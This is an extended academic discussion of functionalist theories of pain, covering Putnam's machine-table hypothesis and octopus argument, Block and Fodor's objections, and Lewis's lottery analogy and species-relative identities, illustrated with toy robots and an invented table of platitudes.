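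In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) defines when a physical system follows a table. It must be possible to match the system's physical states, inputs and outputs to those in the table so that, for every entry, being in the matching physical state and receiving the matching input reliably causes the matching output and next state. Both robots meet this condition for all six entries. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) adds that entries for situations that never arise count too. A robot that is never alone follows the table only if it would rub the spot if everybody left.

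### Putnam's conditions for feeling pain

Putnam called a machine table that is true of a system its *functional organization*, and the state that the system is in at a given time its *total state*. Putnam's hypothesis then consists of four conditions:

1. All organisms that can feel pain are probabilistic automata.
2. Every such organism has at least one functional organization of an appropriate kind.
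3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a functional organization of that kind.
4. For every functional organization of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain when, and only when, it is receiving at least one of them.

Putnam pointed out that condition 1 is empty, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, report his example of a machine with only one state. Anything fits that description if nothing counts as a change of state. Putnam added condition 3 to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain.

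Conditions 2 and 4 are therefore the substantive ones, and they depend on what counts as the "appropriate kind" of organization. Putnam suggested that the organism must have something like a preference function, which ranks outcomes as better or worse, and must be able to learn from experience. It also needs pain sensors, organs that normally signal damage to the body or dangerous temperatures and pressures, and it must rank their signals very low in its preferences. The toy robot has a sensor and a crude preference but can't learn, so it does not meet these requirements. Putnam expected psychologists to make the hypothesis more precise.

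### The argument from octopuses

Putnam's case against the identity theory begins with what its defenders would have to find:

1. If pain is a brain state, there is a physical-chemical state that an organism's brain is in whenever the organism is in pain, and only then.
2. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs such as octopuses can all feel pain, and so might extraterrestrials.
3. One physical-chemical state would therefore have to be possible in all of their brains, and impossible in the brain of any physically possible creature that cannot feel pain.
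4. It is unlikely that any state meets these demands.
5. So pain is probably not a brain state.

This is an argument from likelihood, not a proof. Speaks (2006) stresses in *Putnam on identity theory* that Putnam accepted that identity theory makes sense and objected only that it is very unlikely to be true. Putnam also gave a reason to doubt his own fourth step. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost identical structures, although they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells. Evolution might similarly have produced the same physical basis for pain wherever pain exists, but Putnam called this "an ambitious hypothesis". He cited no physiological evidence that octopus pain differs from human pain.

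One of Putnam's demands is too strong. He required it to be certain, as a matter of natural law, that any extraterrestrial capable of pain would have the proposed brain state "before we can even entertain the supposition that it may be pain". Scientists regularly entertain hypotheses before they are certain of all the consequences. An identity theorist could propose a brain state on the evidence from mammals and accept that a single Martian might refute it. Putnam's argument still shows how much the identity theorist is predicting.

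The fact that brains or robots can be made of different materials is not enough to establish Putnam's conclusion. Block points out that wood, metal and glass can all have the same temperature, because their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy. An identity theorist could hope that human and octopus brains share some physical property of this more abstract kind. Block argues that nobody can think of a plausible candidate. The property would have to be common to everything that follows a given table and absent from everything else. For the toy robot, it would have to belong to lowered levers and charged capacitors, but only in machines wired in the right way.

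Putnam then noted that his opponents take every psychological state to be a brain state, not only pain. If even one state, such as hunger, occurs in both mammals and octopuses but has a different physical basis in each, "the brain-state theory has collapsed". He thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a state exists. This makes the argument against the general theory much stronger, but it adds little to the argument about pain, because pain could be a brain state even if hunger is not.

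An identity theorist might say that pain is the state of having either the human brain state or the octopus one. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. Block and Fodor argued that even if a list of physical states matched pain perfectly, the match might be an accident and not a law of nature. They also argued that the same physical state can realize different psychological states at different times, so it would have to appear on several lists. For example, a charged capacitor makes the electric robot sore, but in a camera it only powers the flash.

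Block and Fodor also offered three kinds of evidence that similar minds can have different physical bases. Early brain injury can cause right-handed people to develop language in the right hemisphere instead of the left. Unrelated species often evolve similar behaviour in response to similar pressures, and their psychology might have converged in the same way. And it is probably possible to build a machine that resembles an organism psychologically but not physically. Only the first was an established finding about the brain, and it concerned language. On pain, they wrote only that there was no particular reason to suppose its physiology in humans has much in common with its physiology in remote species.

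Putnam also had to show that his own hypothesis was more likely than the identity theory. He argued that nobody would call an animal thirsty unless its behaviour seemed to be aimed at drinking and it stopped once it had drunk enough. Any animal that people call thirsty will therefore at least seem to have roughly the same functional organization as other thirsty animals. For this reason, Putnam found it more reasonable to hope for psychological laws that hold across species than for neurophysiological ones. His argument is a good reason to expect rough similarity, but an exact theory needs what he called a "normal form", a standard way of describing the psychology of any species. He acknowledged that finding one would be the difficult step.

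### The cut nerves and the silent sufferer

Putnam thought the main difficulty for the view that pain is a behavioral disposition is to say which disposition it is. The obvious answer, the disposition to behave as if one were in pain, uses the notion of pain to explain pain. Putnam claimed that he could describe the functional state he identified with pain, at least roughly, without using that notion. It is the state of receiving signals from organs whose function is to detect damage or danger to the body, when those signals represent a condition the organism strongly disvalues. The organism will avoid this condition unless it has to endure it to achieve something it values more.

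Putnam's first pair of counterexamples is the two animals with cut motor nerves, only one of which can still feel pain. The second is two people whose outward behaviour might be exactly the same. One has cut pain fibres and feels no pain, while the other feels pain but deliberately suppresses every response because of some strong compulsion. According to Putnam, some philosophers considered the second person conceptually impossible, but their only evidence seemed to be that they couldn't, or didn't want to, conceive of such a person.

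Putnam directed these cases at behaviourists who consider only outward behaviour and stimuli. The two animals might well respond differently if a surgeon operated on their brains. A behaviourist who counts such responses can tell the animals apart, but only by relying on facts about their insides.

The toy robots can stand in for both pairs. Suppose an engineer disconnects the arms of two robots and the bump plate of one of them. If someone knocks both robots, neither arm will ever move, but the robot with the working plate will be sore and the other will be settled. Now suppose the engineer reconnects the arms and makes sure that somebody is always near. Again, neither robot will move after a knock. The robot without a working plate keeps still because it is settled, and the other because it is sore and in company.

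Putnam can describe an individual super-Spartan in the same way. Injury has put him in a state that would make him groan if he did not have a stronger preference for hiding his pain, and his functional organization includes both the state and the preference. The other members of his community never groan either, but this does not matter because Putnam's conditions concern only the organism's own organization. Unlike Lewis, Putnam therefore does not have to say whose behaviour is typical.

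A behaviourist can reply that the sore robot would still rub the spot if everybody left, so being sore may be just a disposition to rub it. But the engineer could change the table so that a sore robot keeps still even when it is alone. The robot would be more like an X-worlder, since nothing that happened to it would ever produce a visible sign that it was sore. The table would still distinguish the two states, because a knock moves the robot from settled to sore and nothing moves it back. Block and Fodor consider it an advantage of machine tables that they can distinguish states that have no behavioural expression, using the relations of those states to other states.

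However, this difference matters very little in such a small machine, since a dent in the robot's side would also record that someone had knocked it. An X-worlder's pain has many more inner effects, such as his private thoughts about screaming, so a functionalist needs a table that includes all his other mental states.

### One total state at a time

Block and Fodor raised the most influential early objection to Putnam's theory, which concerns these other mental states. They considered a simple version of the theory, on which every mental state of an organism is one of the states in the machine table that best describes the organism. They pointed out that people are in many mental states at once. A woman with a headache may also be thirsty, want to catch a bus and believe that she is late. But an automaton is in only one table state at a time, so her headache, thirst, desire and belief can't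 all be table states of the same automaton.

Suppose the toy robot can gain and lose its preference for keeping still in company. It is "guarded" when it has the preference and "open" when it doesn't. Its table now needs four states: settled and open, settled and guarded, sore and open, and sore and guarded. The robot is sore in two of these states, so no single state in the table is the state of being sore. If the robot had ten such yes-or-no features, including soreness, and they varied independently, its table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the robot would be sore in 512 of them.

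Block and Fodor argued that the simple version of functionalism can represent one mental state leading to another, but not two acting at once. This matters for the super-Spartans, who keep quiet because their pain and their wish to hide it act together.

Putnam may not have held the simple version, at least about pain. His fourth condition identifies pain with receiving certain inputs, and an organism can receive the same input in many different total states. He also wrote that an organism's behaviour depends on both its inputs and its total state, which he described as "other values, beliefs, etc." On this reading, a super-Spartan's pain is an input and his ideology is part of his total state, so he can have both at once. But this doesn't work for beliefs and desires, which are not inputs. If they are all part of one total state, Putnam still has to explain what it is to have a particular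 belief.

Block and Fodor themselves suggested solving this problem by modeling an organism as a set of automata that run in parallel and communicate with one another. In the robot, one automaton could be either settled or sore, and another either open or guarded. Each mental state could then be a table state of one of these automata, so Block and Fodor did not think this objection alone refuted the theory.

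They also had objections that introducing parallel automata does not resolve. If two people's pains count as the same only when they lead to the same outputs with the same probabilities, then someone who tends to say "damn" after stubbing a toe has a different type of pain from someone who tends to say "darn". Super-Spartans differ from other people much more than that, which creates a problem for Putnam's account of them. He needs super-Spartans and ordinary people to have the same *kind* of functional organization even though their tables differ, and the theory does not yet explain what makes two tables the same in kind.

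Block and Fodor also argued that a machine table is a finite list, whereas a person could in principle have infinitely many beliefs, such as that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 2 + 2 = 4. They concluded that mental states are more like the *computational states* of a machine, which include any state describable in terms of the machine's inputs, outputs and table states. Being in any one of the 512 states in which the robot is sore would be a computational state. They regarded this as a much weaker claim than Putnam's, since it doesn't say which computational state pain is.

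One of Block and Fodor's objections, if it succeeds, counts against every kind of functionalism. A state might be connected to inputs, outputs and other states exactly as pain is, yet not feel like anything. A functionalist would have to say that a creature in this state is in pain, which Block and Fodor found "totally unacceptable". They allowed that functionalists might reply that the laws of nature make such a state impossible, and they recommended waiting for evidence.

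Putnam himself later attacked the theory. According to Chalmers, Putnam argued in 1988 that anything with the right pattern of inputs and outputs realizes every automaton with that pattern. If so, functionalism would imply behaviourism and could handle the super-Spartans no better. Shagrir (2005), in *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*, calls Putnam the father of this form of functionalism and holds him largely responsible for its demise.

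Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched an object only to the sequence of states that an automaton actually goes through, not to what the automaton would have done with other inputs. But he conceded that a modified version of the argument works, because a system that records all its inputs and has a dial with different positions realizes every automaton with the right inputs and outputs. Chalmers therefore proposed automata whose total states have separate parts, each corresponding to a distinct region of the physical system.

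This proposal also answers the objection about total states, although Chalmers developed it for a different purpose. The robot's total state would be a pair such as [sore, guarded], and the robot would be sore whenever the first member was "sore", whatever the second was. The parts can also interact, so the table can represent a pain and a preference that together keep the robot still.

Putnam's arguments against his rivals do not depend on any of these repairs. In *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, Piccinini (2004) shows that neither the octopus argument nor the cut-nerve argument relies on the assumption that minds have machine tables. Putnam had used similar arguments in earlier papers without this assumption. In a 1962 talk, published as *The mental life of some machines*, he said that a description of a person's functional organization might be "something quite different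 and more complicated" than a machine table. According to Piccinini, Putnam later adopted machine tables without arguing for them, probably because many scientists of the time thought of brains as computers.

Most functionalists have since given up machine tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) attributes this to table states being total states. The usual replacement is Lewis's method, which defines mental states together by their places in a theory. Block gives a miniature example in which the whole theory is that skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and an "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A creature is then in pain if it is in a state that skin damage causes and that causes both an "ouch" and a second state, which in turn causes a wrinkled brow. A creature can be in both states at once, and each state can be physically different in different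 creatures.

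## Lewis's lottery analogy and pain-states relative to a kind

Block's miniature theory describes pain partly as a cause of worry and worry partly as an effect of pain. Defining the two terms separately in this way would be circular. In his 1972 paper, Lewis gives a method for defining all of a theory's mental terms at once, using only non-mental words. The method requires exactly one set of states to fit the theory, which is hard to meet if different states play the pain-role in humans and octopuses.

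### Naming states as a detective names suspects

Lewis's detective tells the guests at a country house that X was once the victim's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic on Tuesday night, and that X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe. The detective never explains the names, but the guests can follow the story because they understand all the other words and can take "X" to name whoever did what X does in the story. Lewis called the new names *T-terms*, for "theoretical", and the words the guests already understood *O-terms*, for "old" or "original". X, Y and Z are ordinary people, so "theoretical" means only that the story introduced their names.

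The detective could have told the same story without names by starting with "There are three people such that...". Philosophers call this version of a theory its *Ramsey sentence*, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Block's theory can go through the same steps:

- The theory: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and an "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow.
- With variables in place of the mental terms: skin damage causes x₁, x₁ causes x₂ and an "ouch", and x₂ causes a wrinkled brow.
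- The Ramsey sentence: there are states x₁ and x₂ such that skin damage causes x₁, x₁ causes x₂ and an "ouch", and x₂ causes a wrinkled brow.

A pair of states *realizes* the theory if the second line is true of them. Lewis then defined pain and worry as the first and second members of the only pair that realizes the theory. In his notation, t stands for the whole list of new terms and T[t] for the theory that contains them, and the definition is

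t = the unique x such that T[x].

The right-hand side contains no mental terms, so the definition is not circular.

For real mental terms, Lewis proposed to use the *platitudes* of common-sense psychology, the generalizations about mental states that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Many describe what a person in certain mental states tends to do, or to feel next, after a certain stimulus. Others classify one state as a kind of another, such as "toothache is a kind of pain". Lewis did not require every platitude to be true, and allowed a set of states to count if it came close enough to satisfying them.

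Nobody ever introduced the word "pain" the way the detective introduced "X". Lewis admitted this. He took from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars the story of a prehistoric genius who invented mental states to explain people's behaviour, and he called it a myth. He thought it might still be a *good* myth, meaning that mental words mean what they would have meant if it were true. He had not tested this hypothesis but offered one piece of evidence for it. Many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible, as one would expect if pain's links to its causes and signs were part of the meaning of "pain". The evidence is weak, because Putnam could reply that behaviourists confuse how people learn the word with what it means.

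### When two sets of suspects fit the story

Carnap had proposed a weaker rule for theoretical terms. On his rule, if anything realizes a theory, its terms name the members of *some* realization, even if there are several. Lewis thought there had to be exactly one, because a detective who uses "X" as a name speaks as if it named one particular person. If two trios fit the story equally well, "X" names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. If no trio fits, "X" is like "the moon of Venus", since Venus has no moon. Putnam had objected that on an account like Lewis's the terms of a refuted theory would be meaningless. Lewis answered that they are meaningful in the same way as the two moon phrases, since people know what each phrase would name if the planet had exactly one moon.

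The uniqueness requirement applies to the whole list of terms, which makes it stricter than it may seem. Lewis considered a case in which the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and also of Green, Peacock and Scarlet. Peacock has Y's part in both trios, yet Lewis was inclined to say that even "Y" names nobody. Now suppose only one state, N, fits the part of pain in Block's theory, but two states, W₁ and W₂, fit the part of worry. Two pairs then realize the theory, (N, W₁) and (N, W₂), so "pain" names nothing, even though N is the only candidate for it. Putnam thought that a single psychological state with different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses would refute the brain-state theory. On a strict reading of Lewis's definition, it would also mean that no mental term names anything.

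Lewis accepted that the mental terms "stand or fall together", and used this to answer another objection. D. M. Armstrong, an Australian philosopher with a very similar theory, had argued that if pain is one state and the belief that one is in pain is another, the belief could occur without the pain. Lewis replied that this depends on the platitudes. Suppose it is a platitude that people never believe they are in pain unless they are, and that this platitude is too important for any set of states to violate. Then, in a given individual or species, two states cannot be pain and the belief that one is in pain if the second ever occurs without the first. Lewis did not say whether he thought the platitude was that important.

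Multiple realization threatens Lewis's argument for the identity theory itself. Suppose physiologists find that neural state N, together with other human states, realizes common-sense psychology, and that a different state O does so in octopuses, together with other octopus states. Lewis's deduction then applies twice:

1. Pain = N (by the definition, common-sense psychology and human physiology).
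2. Pain = O (by the definition, common-sense psychology and octopus physiology).
3. Therefore N = O.

The conclusion is false, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. If the physiologists are right, the false assumption is that common-sense psychology has only one realization, and then "pain" names nothing. Earlier identity theorists, who adopted identities for simplicity, could have accepted the first identity without the second, but on Lewis's account neither is optional.

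### The winning number

Lewis had already given his way out in the 1969 review of Putnam's paper. He denied that pain has to be the same brain state in every creature, and compared it to the winning number in a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the comparison with the numbers 03 and 61. Its statements about pain concern "the physical-chemical realization of pain", but for Lewis this realization is pain itself, so the parallel becomes:

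| The lottery | Pain | What the statement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| There is only one winning number. | Pain is only one physical state. | Per draw; per kind of creature |
| The winning number is 03. | Pain is C-fibre firing. | This week; in humans |
| The winning number is 61. | Pain is something else entirely. | Last week; in molluscs |

The three statements in each of the first two columns seem inconsistent because one thing cannot be identical to two different things. Restoring the missing words removes the inconsistency. "The winning number" picks out a number only relative to a draw, so nobody has to say that 03 is the same number as 61 or that a number has changed. Likewise, if "pain" picks out a state only relative to a kind of creature, the two identities in Lewis's deduction become "pain in humans = N" and "pain in octopuses = O", and it no longer follows that N = O.

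Lewis can make this reply and still require uniqueness, but within each kind of creature instead of across the whole universe. Pain in a given kind is the state that has pain's place in the only set of states that realizes common-sense psychology in that kind. A footnote to the 1972 paper allows for this by saying that the identities may hold in general, for a given species, or for a given person.

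Lewis insisted in 1994 that these restricted identities, which he wrote as "M-in-K = P", are still identities between types. N, the state that plays the role of pain in humans, is a type of state that many people can be in at many different times. He also distinguished "pain in humans is N" from the claim that being a human in pain is the same as being a human in N. The first claim identifies pain in humans with N itself, which might also occur in a creature that is not human. Similarly, a camera with a charged capacitor is in the state that is soreness in electric toy robots, but it is not sore.

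The analogy depends on "pain" working like a description. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, critics of the identity theory argue that identical types must occur together in every possible case, as having a mass of one kilogram and having a mass of 2.2 pounds do, so if pain could occur without N, pain is not N. This argument would not work for the lottery, where the winning number this week is 03 even though it might have been 17, because "the winning number" picks out different numbers in different possible situations. The analogy fails if, as the American philosopher Saul Kripke thought, "pain" is a *rigid designator*, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which it picks out anything.

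Lewis asked his readers to think of a time when they were in severe pain, and then to imagine a situation as similar as possible, except that a different state plays the pain-role and they are in that state instead. He thought they could not tell the two situations apart without a laborious investigation. But if "pain" were rigid, they would not be in pain in the imagined situation, and the difference would be very easy to notice. The argument relies on a disputed assumption, and Lewis conceded that an opponent could resist it. Someone who thinks the way pain feels belongs to the state itself, and not to its role, will expect the difference to be obvious. Block and Fodor's objection about a state that feels like nothing relies on a similar idea.

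Other philosophers have supported Lewis with examples from science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Churchland, Berent Enç and others pointed out that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas but something different in a solid, and that a vacuum can have a temperature even though it contains no molecules. Scientists still treat temperature as a textbook case of reduction, with a separate reduction for each domain. The example helps Lewis less than it seems to, because physicists also have a general definition of temperature, based on how a system's entropy changes with its energy, that covers all of these cases. An opponent can say that temperature is what this general definition describes.

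The lottery is a better model of Lewis's view than jade, another common example. The same number can win one week and lose the next, just as N is pain in humans but may not be pain in a Martian. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but a piece of nephrite is jade wherever it is.

### More than one winner

The rules of a lottery guarantee one winning number per draw, but no law of nature guarantees that each kind of creature has exactly one state that plays the pain-role. A kind could have more than one such state if different states played the role in different members, or if two states played it equally well in a single member.

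Lewis thought in 1994 that there might be variation even among humans, but he warned against finding it too easily. He imagined two calculators of the same design. When they add columns of figures, they store the number to be carried in one of two registers, selected by a switch. If both are carrying seventeen, one may have it in register A and the other in register B. Lewis advised against saying that different states play the role of carrying seventeen in the two machines, because the state of whichever register the switch has selected plays that role in both. He thought the same might be true if some people do a certain kind of thinking on the left side of the brain and others on the right. This is a good reply to Block and Fodor's evidence about language in people with early brain injuries, but only if the two hemispheres use the same mechanism.

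Elliott argues in *Of Mice and Madmen* that Lewis's theory lets in too many candidates even when every creature works in the same way. Lewis's 1980 definition allows a state to play a role in a population as long as there are few exceptions, whoever they are. Elliott imagines six mice, each with five neurons that are either type a or type b. Mouse 1 has five a-type neurons, mouse 2 has four, and so on down to mouse 6, which has none. Mice 1 to 3, which have mostly a-type neurons, behave in one way, and mice 4 to 6 behave in another. Mouse psychology contains only two mental states, each of which typically causes one of these kinds of behaviour.

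If the definition allows one exception in each group, it does not settle which mental state any of the mice is in. The obvious division puts mice 1 to 3 in the first state and mice 4 to 6 in the second. The definition fits equally well if mice 1, 2 and 6 are in the first state and mice 3, 4 and 5 are in the second, with mice 6 and 3 as the exceptions. There are 16 acceptable ways to divide the mice. In 12 of them mouse 3 is in the first state, and in the other four it is an exception in the second. Every other mouse can likewise be put in either state.

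The human population is so large that swapping one person's condition for another's makes no difference to what is typical. Suppose Lennie is in N and George is not. Then N fits the pain-role no better than an artificial state that is just like N except that it includes George's condition and excludes Lennie's. Elliott concludes that, as Lewis formulated the theory, anyone could count as being in pain. He takes this as a reason to repair the theory rather than reject it, and one repair he considers is to prefer more *natural* states. Lewis described natural properties as those whose instances share some aspect of their intrinsic nature, unlike properties that things can have in miscellaneous ways. Elliott warns that this repair has its own difficulties, but it is reasonable for Lewis, who already relied on naturalness to limit what people can believe and desire.

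A preference for natural states would not help us choose between two equally natural states. An engineer could build a toy robot with both a brass lever and a capacitor, so that a knock lowers the lever and charges the capacitor, and either is enough to make the arm rub the spot. Two states in one machine would then occupy the role of soreness. By Lewis's 1972 rule, "soreness" would name nothing in this robot, which is a harsh result, since the robot differs from the others only in having a spare part.

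By 1994, Lewis preferred a view he took from the philosopher Hartry Field, that such a name refers ambiguously to both candidates. He said the same about "the moon of Mars". On this view, "the moon of Mars orbits Mars" is true whichever moon is meant, but "the moon of Mars is Phobos" is true only if Phobos is meant.

This change solves some of the problems. When W₁ and W₂ both fill the role of worry but only N fills the role of pain, "worry" is ambiguous, but "pain" refers to N on both readings. In the robot with the spare part, the lever is down whenever the capacitor is charged, so "the robot is sore" has the same truth value on both readings.

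Treating "pain" as ambiguous helps much less when the two states occur in different individuals. Suppose half of all humans have N₁ when they are hurt and the other half have N₂. If Lennie is screaming and is in N₁, then "Lennie is in pain" is true on one reading of "pain" and false on the other. A theory that leaves unsettled whether Lennie is in pain is badly wrong. Lewis would do better to say there are two kinds of human, each with its own pain-state.

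### Kinds within kinds

Lennie belongs to several kinds at once, since he is a human, a mammal and a vertebrate, and also the sole member of a kind of his own. This differs from a lottery, where a draw is not part of a larger draw with its own winning number. Often the difference will cause no trouble. If N plays the pain-role in all mammals but not in fish, then pain in humans and pain in mammals are both N, and there may be no single state that is pain in vertebrates.

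Different states can also play the pain-role at different levels. Humans are a small minority of mammals, so one state could play the role in mammals, with few exceptions, even if a different state plays it in humans. Lennie might then be in pain by the human standard but not by the mammalian one. A lottery ticket is in a similar position only if it is entered in two draws, and then there is no problem in saying that it won one and lost the other. It is much harder to accept that a man with a broken leg is in pain as a human but not as a mammal. Lewis therefore needs a way to choose the appropriate kind, which he tried to supply in 1980.

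The obvious way to avoid double occupancy is to choose narrower kinds. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed Lewis's reply into a theory of *local reductions*. A local reduction is a law that a creature with a certain physical structure is in a given mental state if and only if it is in a given physical state. Kim admitted that the relevant structures would probably be narrower than biological species. The philosopher Ronald Endicott pointed out how much the physical basis of a mental function can change within one human brain, through injury, development and the changing demands of a task. The kind may therefore have to be one person during one period of life.

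Terence Horgan, another critic of reduction, went further in 1993, writing that "Multiple realizability might well begin at home." He thought that, for all anyone knew, even one person at one moment might have radically different neural states that realize the same type of mental state. Horgan was writing about states such as belief, not pain, and stressed that this was only a possibility. If it is true of any mental state, narrowing the kind will not isolate a single realizer for that state, because no kind is narrower than one person at one moment.

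One problem with narrowing the kind, even before it reaches that limit, is that the identities become less interesting. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Endicott argued that a type can become so narrow that there is no longer any point in calling the result a reduction of types rather than an identity between tokens. "Pain in Lennie this afternoon is N" is still formally an identity of types, since Lennie could be in N twice in one afternoon. But a physiologist would learn hardly anything more from it than from being told that each of this afternoon's pains was some physical event or other.

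Putnam, Jerry Fodor and others also objected that scientists look for the broadest generalizations they can find, and that narrow mental types would exclude those that hold across species, such as that animals learn to avoid what has hurt them. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober replied that scientists don't always aim for the broadest generalizations. Lewis can also state the generalization about learning without a shared pain-state, by saying that each kind of animal learns to avoid what causes the state that is pain in that kind. To do so, he must say what makes all of these states pains, and his answer would be that they play the same role.

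The most serious problem concerns the word "typically", which lets Lewis count a paralysed man as being in pain only if he is an exception within some population. If an unusual brain puts him in a kind of his own, he is no longer an exception, and no state of his typically causes anyone in that kind to cry out. An X-worlder with a unique brain would raise the same problem. Lewis therefore needs kinds narrow enough to have only one realizer each but broad enough for silent sufferers to be rare. A person whose brain and behaviour are both unusual may not belong to any such kind, at least among actual people.

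### "The octopus and I are both in pain"

The lottery analogy suggests how one sentence can attribute pain to creatures of two kinds even if "pain" names a different state in each kind. Suppose Anna won last week with 61 and Ben won this week with 03. "Anna and Ben both had the winning number" is true if it means that each had the winning number for their own draw, but false if it means that they had the same winning number. Similarly, "the octopus and I are both in pain" could mean that each is in the state that is pain for its own kind, which is true if the speaker is in N and the octopus is in O. It could also mean that both are in a single state, pain, which is false if N and O have only their role in common.

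People who say such things about animals presumably mean something that can be true, so Lewis needs the first reading. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities* examines whether Lewis's theory of language can provide it. Schwarz began with the condition that, necessarily, a creature is in pain if and only if it is in a state that plays the pain-role in normal members of its kind. In Lewis's theory of language, what a word applies to can depend on the *context* in which someone uses it and on an *index*, which includes the possible world under discussion. Schwarz looked for where the dependence on kinds could enter.

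It cannot come from the context alone. Even if the context of a conversation about humans determines that "pain" refers to N, Schwarz's condition is supposed to hold necessarily, and it would fail in possible worlds where some other state plays the pain-role in humans. A context that selects one kind would also not work for a sentence about both a human and an octopus.

Specifying a possible world is also not enough to fix what "pain" refers to. Suppose that in some world, state A plays the pain-role in humans and state B plays it in Martians, and that Martians are sometimes in A, which has some other role in them. If "pain" refers to A in that world, Martians in B are not in pain. If it refers to B, humans in A are not in pain. If it refers to both, Martians count as being in pain when they are only in A.

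Schwarz's solution was to let "pain" apply to A in humans and to B in Martians, but not to A in Martians. This makes the condition true in every world. Oddly, it also means that pain in humans is not a part of pain, because "pain in humans" refers to A wherever it occurs, including in Martians, while "pain" excludes A in Martians. Worse for Lewis, "pain" now seems to refer to the shared, higher-level property that role functionalists call pain. Schwarz admitted he was not happy with this as an interpretation of Lewis, since it contradicts some of what Lewis wrote.

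*Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities II* proposes what was meant to be a better solution, on which "pain" contains a hidden variable for a population. In a simple sentence such as "Fred has pain", the variable almost always stands for Fred's own population. The sentence can hardly mean that Fred has what counts as pain for Jones the penguin. Discussing a similar question, Schwarz gave the example "for any bird, there is some elephant that is taller". Here "taller" is short for "taller than this bird", and the bird changes as the sentence ranges over all birds. In the same way, "the octopus and I are both in pain" can use the octopus's population for the octopus and the speaker's for the speaker. The sentence is then true, and "pain" still picks out a realizer each time.

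The hidden variable works less well in sentences that don't attribute pain to anyone in particular. "Pain is unpleasant" has no subject whose kind could determine the population, so context has to determine it, as it does for the word "relevant" when a speaker doesn't say what something is relevant to. This is harmless if the sentence is about humans or generalizes about every kind. But people also say things like "pain is something that octopuses and humans have in common", which Lewis can't make true by choosing a population, because neither N nor O is common to both. Lewis could reply that the speaker means *being in pain*, which he distinguished from pain itself and agreed in 1994 is a single property of everyone in pain, whatever their kind. The lottery makes this distinction look natural, since having a winning number is plainly not a number. But most people who talk about pain have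 never drawn a similar distinction, and role functionalists deny that they need to.

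## How vague the pain-role is, and whether that matters

Lewis and the role functionalists agree that a creature is in pain because it is in a state that plays the pain-role, but none of them has written the role out in full. One complaint is that nobody can list the platitudes that make it up. A critic can also object that some of the platitudes are false, in which case no state fits them all. And some creatures may fit only part of the list, which leaves it unclear whether they are in pain.

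Lewis partly conceded the complaint about the list. In 1972 he had told readers to collect all the platitudes they could think of, but by 1994 he thought that common-sense psychology is tacit, like knowledge of grammar. English speakers can hear that "a red big bus" sounds wrong without being able to state the rule. Likewise, people can tell that it would be strange to sprain an ankle and then happily go dancing on it, without being able to state the principles behind this judgement. If Lewis is right, the pain-role can be fairly definite even though nobody can write it down. But his recipe for defining pain assumes that someone has elicited the principles, and until someone does, philosophers can test the recipe only on samples of them.

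### "Pain" as a cluster concept

Putnam first said his hypothesis was no vaguer than the hypothesis that pain is a brain state, and soon afterwards said it was far less vague, because researchers can investigate it by building mechanical models of organisms. He thought this was much of what psychologists do anyway. This is a fair reply for a scientific hypothesis, which can start out vague and become more precise. Lewis can't use it as easily, because he was describing what the word "pain" already means. Only research into how people use the word could make his definition more precise.

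In his earlier paper, Putnam called "pain" a *cluster concept*, meaning that people apply the word using many criteria rather than a single definition. He thought that all the criteria could be *synthetic*, meaning that none is true simply because of what "pain" means. The only satisfactory way to say what the word means is therefore to give an exact synonym, such as the German "Schmerz", although there are countless ways to say what pain is. A behaviourist might agree and add that "pain" stands for a cluster of responses, but Putnam thought that pain causes the responses and that they help people identify it.

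Lewis also relied on a cluster of platitudes about pain, but he thought it analytic, or true by meaning, that either pain does not exist or most of our platitudes about it are true. Any one of them could still turn out to be false. Putnam, by contrast, was willing to describe worlds in which pain has none of its usual causes or effects.

### Ten platitudes

Lewis allowed for false platitudes by using "a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of them". A conjunction joins statements with "and", and a disjunction joins them with "or". If there were only three platitudes, A, B and C, and "most" meant at least two, the cluster would be "A and B, or A and C, or B and C, or all three". A state could then fit the cluster even if one platitude were false of it.

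The table below applies the same device to ten platitudes. The list and scores are invented for illustration. The example is simpler than Lewis's theory, in which the cluster covers all mental states at once. Each score concerns what the state typically does in that group, setting aside the indeterminacy Elliott finds in defining states by what is typical.

| Platitude | Ordinary human | Octopus | Super-Spartan |
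|---|---|---|---|
| Injury usually causes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It causes distress | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| It causes a wish for it to stop | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| It causes the belief that one is in pain | Yes | No | Yes |
| It makes one say, if asked, that one is in pain | Yes | No | Yes |
| It causes groaning or crying out | Yes | No | No |
| It shows in the face | Yes | No | No |
| It causes flinching or pulling away | Yes | Yes | No |
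| It makes one nurse a part of the body | Yes | Yes | No |
| It interrupts what one is doing | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **10** | **4 to 6** | **5** |

Suppose that "most" means at least six of the ten platitudes. There are 210 ways to choose six of them, 120 ways to choose seven, 45 to choose eight, 10 to choose nine and one to choose all ten, so the cluster is a disjunction of 386 conjunctions. A state satisfies the disjunction if at least six of the platitudes are true of it.

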